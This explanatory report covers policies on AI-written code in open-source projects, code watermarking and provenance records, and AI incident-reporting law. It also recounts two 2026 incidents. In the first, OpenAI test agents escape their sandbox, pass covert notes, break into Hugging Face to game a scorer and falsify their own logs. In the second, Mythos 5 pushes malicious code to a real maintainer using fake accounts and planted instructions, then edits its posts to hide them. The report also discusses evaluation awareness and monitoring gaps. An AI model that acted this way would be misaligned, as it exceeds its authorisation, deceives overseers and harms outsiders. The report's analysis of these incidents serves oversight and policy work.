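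On 15 October, Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel had removed the requirement, but Linuxiac noted a day later that nobody had merged the change yet. The tag has since disappeared from the kernel's official instructions, *AI Coding Assistants*. These still forbid AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. A person must add that line, review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it.

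The Linux kernel project still asks contributors, in its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, to disclose which tools they used, for which parts, and with what prompts. Maintainers may then test the change more thoroughly, put it at the back of the queue or reject it. Contributors must also be able to explain and defend everything they submit. Maintainers can check this by asking questions, whereas nobody can check a claim about who typed the code. The check is imperfect because a contributor can paste the question into the same model and send back its answer.

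| Project | AI-written contributions | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Forbidden | Contributors' honesty |
| NetBSD | Forbidden without written approval | The author's answer to the developer who commits the code |
| Linux kernel | Allowed | A person's sign-off, and maintainers' questions and tests |
| webpack | Allowed if the contributor has reviewed them | The contributor's ability to answer questions during review |

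webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, from a project that makes a tool for building websites, treats the contributor as the author whatever tools they used. Kubernetes, which manages programs across large groups of servers, takes a middle course. It requires disclosure but forbids crediting an AI in the permanent record of changes, according to a message on the kernel's mailing list.

### Would a procurement ban work?

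Sandelin argues against a defence ban in three steps. Modern software contains code from so many sources that some of it is bound to be AI-written. Nobody can identify that code by looking at it. If an organisation forbids AI tools, its programmers will use them secretly.

The first step of Sandelin's argument is the strongest. Sandelin imagines a ministry buying a command-and-control system. Even if the vendor's own programmers avoid AI, the system depends on open-source libraries, which depend on other libraries, and all of it runs on Linux and on firmware from hardware companies that reveal little about how they work. The best-known figures for AI's share of code come from the companies selling the tools, but there is some academic evidence on adoption. A study of more than 129,000 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub found that 16 to 23 percent had adopted coding agents, according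 to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026).

That is the share of projects that use agents, and a project may have used one for only a few lines, but even that is enough to break a ban. If a program had 20 components, drawn at random from projects of which 16 percent use agents, the chance that none came from such a project would be 0.84 to the power of 20, or about 3 percent. In practice, developers don't choose components at random, and they may use releases from before a project adopted AI. But real programs often have hundreds of components, which makes such projects harder to avoid.

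A ministry could freeze every component at a version from before AI coding tools existed, but it would then miss years of security fixes. A strict ban on AI-written code would also exclude many fixes because AI wrote them. The kernel's instructions require an AI assistant that finds a bug to also write and test a fix, because maintainers have wasted so much time on unverified reports. A ministry that refused AI-written code would have to leave such a flaw open or pay someone to rewrite the patch by hand.

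The ministry could instead do as Gentoo does and apply the ban only to code the vendor writes for this contract. That is much more practical, but the ban would not cover most of the software in the finished system.

### Can a detector find AI-written code?

For the second step, Sandelin compares code to a brick wall, which does not show whether the bricklayer was left-handed. A short function does not show whether a person or an AI wrote it, but over thousands of lines, habits of naming, commenting and structure may add up to a recognisable style. A detector can therefore estimate the probability that AI wrote the code. Whether that estimate justifies rejecting somebody's work or cancelling a contract depends on the detector's error rate.

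AI-written code is easiest to detect when the tool that writes it deliberately leaves a statistical signal in it, called a watermark. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) adds one by instructing the model to choose names and comments that begin with certain letters, which are determined by a secret key. Anyone with the key can count how many names begin with those letters and calculate how likely that number would be by chance. The paper tests this method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on two collections of fairly short Python exercises. In most configurations, it detected more than 90 percent of the marked programs and wrongly flagged between 1 and 5 percent of unmarked ones. The marked code still worked in about 90 percent of cases.

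Editing can weaken such a mark. Suppose programmers naturally begin 55 percent of their names with letters on the secret list, which is within the range the researchers measured, and a marked program has 40 names, 34 of which begin with listed letters. Chance alone would produce that many in fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs, so the detector flags it. If a programmer who doesn't know about the list then renames half of the variables, about 28 of the 40 names will still begin with listed letters, but chance would produce at least that many in about 4 percent of ordinary programs. A detector set to wrongly flag only 1 in 100 ordinary programs would miss this one. Someone who wanted to remove the mark could have an AI tool rename everything in a few seconds.

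Even good error rates cause trouble when most of the code is innocent. If *p* is the true share of AI-written submissions, *t* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of human-written ones that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of accusations that are correct is

*p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If 100 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 90 submissions correctly and 45 wrongly, so one flag in three is false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would lower that to 1 in 11, which might be accurate enough for deciding whom to question, but not for punishing anyone.

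These error rates are also for watermarked code, which the tool marked as its own output. A programmer breaking a ban can choose a tool that adds no mark, such as an open-weight model on a home computer. A detector would then have only style to judge by and would probably do worse, especially after a person has edited the code. Programmers who read AI-written code all day may also start to write like it. Sandelin's wall is a slight exaggeration, but he is right that a buyer can't enforce a ban by inspecting what it bought.

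### Would programmers hide it?

Sandelin's third step is that programmers have an incentive to use AI whatever their organisation's policy says, because it helps them finish more work and the organisation's performance measures reward that. He cites surveys, without identifying them, in which most developers admit to using AI regardless of the rules. The kernel's experience supports him. Its contributors could use AI freely and only had to add one line when they did, yet many left it out. Programmers who could lose their jobs for admitting they used AI would have more reason to keep quiet.

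But a defence contractor, unlike an open-source project, owns its employees' computers, can block AI services on its network and can log what people install. Some classified work takes place on networks with no internet connection. An engineer could still retype a function from a phone, but large-scale use would be difficult to hide. Governments enforce many rules whose violation can't be detected in the finished product. For example, inspectors visit factories to check for child labour because a shirt doesn't show who sewed it.

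A ban on using AI to write code for a particular weapon system, on machines the contractor controls, is therefore easier to enforce than Sandelin suggests. His objection applies fully to a ban covering everything a ministry buys. He is also right that a badly enforced ban can be worse than none, because if programmers use AI secretly, the organisation has no logs of what the models wrote and cannot arrange extra review for it.

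### What each record proves

Defenders of bans sometimes expect better record-keeping to solve the problem. Several kinds of record are useful, but they answer different questions.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commit | Someone with a particular digital key approved this change | Whether a person or a model wrote it, and whether the key's owner is honest |
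| Signed build record | The build system reported using these files and tools | Whether the files were safe, or the build system itself compromised |
| Software bill of materials | The supplier listed these components | Whether the list is complete, and who wrote each component |
| Watermark | The code very probably came from a tool using a particular key | Anything about unmarked code |
| Proof of compilation | This program came from exactly this source code and this compiler | Whether the source code or the compiler was malicious from the start |

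The kernel's "Signed-off-by" line is weaker than a signed commit in one respect, because it is ordinary typed text, and its value is legal and social. Fahad and colleagues recommend that a verified person cryptographically sign every change, including those an AI wrote, so that someone is accountable. The signature would show who approved a change but would not establish who or what wrote it.

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the form a machine runs. A customer who receives only the translated program cannot easily tell whether it matches the source code that an auditor examined. The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which someone else repeats the translation and checks that every byte is the same. The check often fails for innocent reasons, such as a slightly different version of a tool.

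*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) describes a check that doesn't need a second build. The supplier and customer first agree on a compiler and record its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The supplier then runs the compiler inside a virtual machine that turns a trace of every instruction into a short mathematical proof. The customer checks this proof against the fingerprints of the source code, the compiler and the finished program, and the check fails if anyone has changed one of them.

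Ron and Monperrus tried this on 200 randomly generated programs and 52 source files from two widely used cryptography libraries. All 252 compiled and passed verification, and the system caught every attempt at tampering. However, the compiler was a small one written for teaching, and compiling single files is far simpler than building an operating system.

The method detects a compiler that somebody swapped after the agreement, but not one that was already malicious when it was agreed on. It also doesn't detect a backdoor that a programmer or a model put in the source code before compilation. In both cases the proof is still valid, and in the second the finished program contains the backdoor. A navy with a perfect set of all five records would know a great deal about where its software came from, but it wouldn't know from them whether an attacker can break into it.

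The XZ Utils backdoor shows that malicious code can come from an author who looks trustworthy, without any AI involved. The contributor behind it was well known to the project, so a signature on the malicious change would have been genuine. Neither a ban on AI-written code nor a rule requiring known authors would have made a difference. Sandelin recounts that the engineer who caught the backdoor was testing a database and noticed that connections were taking half a second too long.

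The malicious instruction in the official release of Amazon's coding assistant was plain-language text telling the AI to wipe users' computers and delete their cloud resources. A list of software components might well not include such text.

### Is AI-written code less secure?

A ban would be easier to justify if AI-written code clearly had more security flaws than human code. Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. A useful study would have to give people and current models the same tasks and count the exploitable flaws in the code each produces.

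Sandelin reports a Stanford experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that it was secure. Developers who wrote the least secure code rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 out of 5, while those who wrote the most secure code rated it at 1.5. The study dates from 2022 and today's models are far more capable, so it is better evidence about overconfidence than about current flaw rates.

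Sandelin also cites a September 2025 analysis of a very large company, where teams using AI assistants produced ten times as many security findings while working four times as fast, or two and a half times as many findings for the same amount of work. But a finding is usually a scanner warning, and many of these are harmless. The teams may also have had different kinds of work. The studies of controller code by Kim and Chen and their colleagues used newer models, but they measured whether programs worked, not whether an attacker could exploit them.

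Human code is hardly a high standard, since much of the software that Project Glasswing searched is older than AI coding tools. People also often miss flaws in review. Thirty professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known vulnerabilities and found a third of them on average, and one in five developers found none. Sandelin adds that telling reviewers to concentrate on security improved detection eightfold. Detection can't exceed 100%, so the baseline must have been much lower than a third, perhaps in a different experiment. Still, the instruction is easy to give, and it helps whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

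The amount of code may matter more than the flaw rate. If a model introduces half as many flaws per thousand lines as a person but writes four times as much code, the team ships twice as many flaws unless it also reviews more. A limit on how much code a team may release without proper review would address this directly, and an auditor could check it from the team's records.

### What disclosure and liability can still do

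The best argument for disclosure is that if researchers found that a popular model had been adding a subtle weakness to login code for six months, even an incomplete record of AI use would give investigators a place to start. Sandelin, who opposes bans, wants suppliers to keep such records for this reason. He estimates that most coding tools rely on three or four underlying models, so one compromised model could affect a great many products.

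The kernel's original tag would have suited this purpose because it named the model and its version. Brauner's change removed that information, and Levin's removed the rest. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog, objects that nobody will now be able to tell easily whether AI-written code caused a serious defect. Contributors may still describe their tools in the message they send with a change, but that message is not kept in the permanent record of changes, so an investigator would have to search old emails.

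The loss is smaller than it looks, because a tag on 10 percent of changes could never have shown that the other 90 percent were written without AI. One participant on the kernel's mailing list predicted that the worst AI-written submissions would always lack the tag. An attacker would certainly leave it out. Disclosure works better when the tool records it automatically. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, found it easy to have his coding agent note whether it had helped with the design, the code or the tests. A defence contractor could require such notes from every approved tool, along with the model's version, and keep them where its programmers can't delete them.

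A ban can also be useful as a promise, even if the buyer cannot police it. If a contractor certifies that no AI wrote the code and a former employee later produces chat logs showing otherwise, the buyer can cancel the contract without proving that the code was bad. But honest firms will refuse to sign or will charge more, while careless ones will sign and hope not to be caught. If most suppliers break the promise, officials can also choose which ones to punish.

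The kernel and webpack avoid much of this problem by holding contributors responsible for their code without requiring proof of who wrote it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) takes a similar approach to programs that people create by describing them to an AI. It holds users responsible for checking the result and advises organisations to require more review and testing as the risk rises, with far more scrutiny for a login system or critical infrastructure software than for a prototype. It also warns that models tend to agree with their users, so a programmer who asks "this is secure, isn't it?" shouldn't treat a yes as evidence that the code is secure.

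Liability gives a contractor a reason to test its code, but that incentive is limited by how much the contractor can afford to lose. A three-person firm that supplies the software for a city's pumps could not pay for the damage from a week without water, so the city would still need to test the software itself or hire someone who can.

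## The Hugging Face breach: laws aimed at AI developers

A three-person software supplier can't pay for a disaster, but the few companies that train the most capable AI models are mostly rich. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at these companies, which the states call frontier developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. California officials later said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in the state's law.

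### What happened

OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to find the models' maximum ability. The agents had no direct internet access. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

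The trouble began in May, when agents in training found that they could use an internal system to leave notes for one another and reach the internet. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
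| 5 July | OpenAI's security team starts work on an outage that the agents caused; its repairs also erase the notes |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents restore their message board and their internet access |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags unusual activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and says so publicly |

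Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. In its disclosure, reported in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not know whose it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

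OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. The groups counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce an answer to any task, and that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it look as if they had solved the tasks properly. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions. None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

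The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, meaning the data of its own customers.

Some important facts are still missing. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it gave the agents, which would help show how hard the company pushed them. The outside researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The period they studied ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert.

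Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar incidents there have been. California sued the company in November, and the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. The figures come from the company's opponent in a lawsuit, and they depend heavily on what counts as losing control.

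### Who counts as a frontier developer

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is classed as "large" and has extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same computing threshold but does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also applies to frontier developers. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically.

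Counting operations is practical because a company can estimate the number before it starts training, and a small firm can see at once that it is exempt. But the number measures how much computing went into a model and is a poor measure of what the model can do. If training methods become ten times more efficient, a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations will need only 3 × 10²⁵, and its developer can build an equally capable model without being covered by the law.

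The threshold also affects which incidents the law covers, because its incident categories refer to a "frontier model". OpenAI described its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its August summary doesn't give the number of operations for either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at an August hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

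Legislators could add an alternative criterion for coverage, such as a high score on a test of hacking ability. That would reflect the danger more closely, but the developer would run the test that determines whether the law applies to it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report any of four kinds of critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

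| Reportable incident | The July breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury | No deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below either figure |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no deaths or injuries |
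| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Arguable |

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if it physically hurts someone. An agent that shut down a city's water-billing system for a month would not qualify. Arnold and Llerena object that a government will hear about mass deaths anyway and needs the information before they happen.

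The remaining category, deception, is reportable only if the model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish their tasks. The evidence about tampered logs has since made deception much easier to argue. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than the people supervising them, but OpenAI ran the scorer, and false logs would mislead any supervisor who relied on them.

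The breach arguably meets the condition about evaluations too. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the financial loss was small and nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk a little. But OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said it showed that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". After saying this publicly, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

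The case for reporting is therefore stronger than it looked in July. But OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, and the detailed findings did not appear until 26 August. To decide whether to report, a developer may have to answer questions about deception and risk that only a full investigation can settle, and it has an interest in answering them in its own favour. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a brief summary.

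Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told the hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings, but the office still defended a narrow reading of SB 53 in a later statement to Mission Local, saying the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). This suggests that the company saw gaps in the law, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI thinks the existing law required a report.

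The attorney general's lawsuit instead cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tested its models and exposed the public to danger. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. That is very little for OpenAI unless the court finds a great many violations, so an order to change its practices would matter more. OpenAI responds that it has been open about the incident and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

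### A model that nobody sold

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI never released the model or planned to. The distinction matters because some laws begin to apply only when a company sells a product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, would not cover a model used only for research inside the company that built it.

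The Act would more easily cover the maker of the third-party software through which the agents got out. If that company sells in the EU, it would probably now have to report an exploited flaw of this kind, and its duty to report would be clearer than that of the company whose agents exploited the flaw.

SB 53 does better, because its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't depend on whether the model is on sale. But developers don't have to publish a report on a new frontier model until they release it. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and the California Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests. The summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, but the developer writes the assessment and decides which dangers deserve attention.

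Internal models may well be more dangerous than public ones, because they are usually more capable and researchers often run them with fewer restrictions. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often its agents tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. An inspector who examined only that product would therefore have seen much safer behaviour than OpenAI's own systems were exposed to.

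### Proposals and promises

The responses to the breach differ in whether they bind anyone, and in how much they would have changed in July.

| Response | Binding? | Likely effect in July |
|---|---|---|
| Safety law with outside audits | Yes | An auditor might have noticed that nobody was monitoring these tests |
| Established security practice | Only if a law or contract requires it | Stronger isolation and a faster response to the signs in May |
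| Federal AI safety institute | It would be, but it is only a proposal | Possible limits on how OpenAI trained the research model |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Companies must answer, but it sets no safety rules | Little, because it came afterwards |
| White House Accord | No | Some benefit from an outside auditor, and probably little from another internal team |

Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, argues that safeguards should be required by law because a company under pressure to release its next model can abandon a voluntary one when it becomes inconvenient. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach.

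A shutdown switch would have helped only once somebody knew to use it, and OpenAI didn't know until 19 July at the earliest. An audit looks more useful. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. An auditor could have found that gap by comparing a list of tests with a list of monitors. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitor using lessons from the attack.

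The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia's organisation, puts more weight on established security practice. Much of OpenAI's repair list supports this. The company is isolating untrusted code more strictly, preventing one failure from exposing a whole network, keeping better logs, and deciding in advance who can stop a test, none of which is a new idea. Ordinary incident handling should also have brought the observations from late May to the people repairing the system in July.

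Established practice does less to address why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The company now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible, a measure that a conventional security checklist would not include. The two groups' positions are compatible, since a law could require sound security and let engineers choose the methods.

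Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Representative Ro Khanna wants an AI safety institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which models can learn to cheat for higher scores. Unlike rules triggered by release, such an institute could supervise a model that is never released. It would need staff able to judge a training run in progress, and other understaffed regulators have struggled. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development. A pause would have prevented the July test if it had covered research models, but companies in countries without a pause could continue development.

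The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing powers. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas can bring out facts that a company would rather not volunteer. But the FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, and a company can avoid a charge of deception by promising less. A developer that had never described its tests as isolated would have been less exposed to that charge than OpenAI, even though it was no safer.

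The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) dates from 29 September. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls it a "self-regulatory safety framework". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

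OpenAI already had a safety committee and a safety advisory group in July, so another team would probably not have stopped the attack. An independent auditor would be a bigger change, especially one who can see unreleased models and report to someone outside the company. The accord's deadlines don't guarantee an auditor with that access and independence. The payment-card scans showed how lenient assessors can be when the firms they assess choose and pay them.

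### Would wider reporting help?

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. They would let an agency adjust the list of reportable events over time and investigate serious cases. For unreleased models they favour periodic reports, which are less burdensome than a separate report before each launch and don't encourage companies to rush their assessments.

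OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more in July than SB 53 requires. It published a 37-page report and gave outsiders about 1,300 agent transcripts, which they used to produce a 91-page report. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. A company faces much less pressure to disclose an attack when the victim hasn't noticed it, or when the agents damage only the developer's own systems. If California's figures are right, most of OpenAI's incidents stayed private.

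The cost of reporting is manageable if the first notice is short and the full report can wait until the emergency is over. The number of reports could be a bigger problem. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and an agency that received a report of every attempt would soon stop reading them. A simpler rule would require a report whenever an AI agent gains access to a system that its developer had not authorised it to use. Engineers can usually tell this from records, without deciding whether a model meant to deceive anyone. The July breach would clearly have qualified, as would the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet in May.

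Confidentiality is harder to get right. Incident reports may describe trade secrets or unrepaired flaws, so SB 53 reasonably exempts them from public-records requests. But if a report stays in one state office, other developers that use the same vulnerable software learn nothing from it. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies may share from companies' assessments of internal use, because the federal government is usually better placed to act on a threat to national security. A separate technical warning to affected companies could omit the developer's name and research plans.

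The most serious objection is that a duty to report what you find is also a reason not to look. Monitoring is worth paying for when

*q* × (*V* − *R*) > *m*

where *q* is the chance that monitoring finds a problem, *V* is what the company saves by catching it, *R* is what reporting it costs in staff time and reputation, and *m* is the cost of the monitoring.

Suppose monitoring a set of tests costs a company $200,000 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a problem worth $5 million to catch. Without a reporting duty, the expected gain is $500,000, so the company monitors. If each report costs it $4 million, the expected gain falls to $100,000, less than the cost of monitoring, and the company is better off not looking. If confidentiality and a short form cut the cost of a report to $1 million, the expected gain is $400,000 and monitoring is worthwhile again. The calculation understates the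 incentive to monitor where outsiders are likely to discover the problem anyway, as Hugging Face did, because ignorance then saves the company much less.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, which lowers *R*, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments so that companies can't avoid reporting by doing weaker ones. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and a law could require all frontier developers to do at least the same. An inspector could confirm from the logs that the monitor had been running, but would find it much harder to tell whether it would detect an attack unlike the one in July.

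## Testing AI behaviour: what a passed test can show

A week after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests were attacking real people. AISI is a government laboratory that tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. A regulator that wanted proof of a model's good behaviour would probably ask a body like AISI for it.

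### The July test

AISI ran a standard hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In each run, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5.

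In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and it tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

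Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that the exercise had no solution within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed on 28 July, when a test machine sent data through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team stopped every run within an hour.

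### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer in its written reasoning as a "persona", meaning a simulated character in the exercise. If it had good grounds for thinking so, clearer instructions might have prevented the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the incident without an internet connection, while another AI model imitated the websites' responses.

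During a long task, software periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. With all 16 statements added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

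They also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation. After about four of the added statements, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for three of them the gap nearly vanished when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. An inspector who asked these models about the rules would therefore have heard mostly correct answers and learned little about what the models would do.

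Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It often cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was fake. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported carrying on with the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training too strongly rewarded finishing tasks, but had no access to Anthropic's training records to confirm it.

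### Why the newer models' results are hard to read

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises, again fully simulated, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Delivered malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
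| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

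Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but the newer models' output also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5's output raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Recognising a test in this way is called evaluation awareness. In the replays, models whose output mentioned a possible alignment test generally did not attack.

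Better training and better recognition of tests would each lower the attack rate, and both may well have happened. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. I think they are right on this evidence, because nobody has measured how the newer models behave in the same situation when they don't suspect a test.

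A model may recognise a test without saying so, so the runs in which it never mentioned being tested may include some in which it recognised the test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45 percent of its answers. The question itself may have prompted some of these answers, because it invites the model to think about the purpose.

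GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32 percent could, by contrast, be too high. In 89 percent of its runs, it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might attack less if it thought its surroundings were real. A failed test is still stronger evidence than a passed one, because models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated, and OpenAI has found models describing ordinary internal work as a simulation in 0.76 percent of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model states that nothing is real.

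### How much a clean record proves

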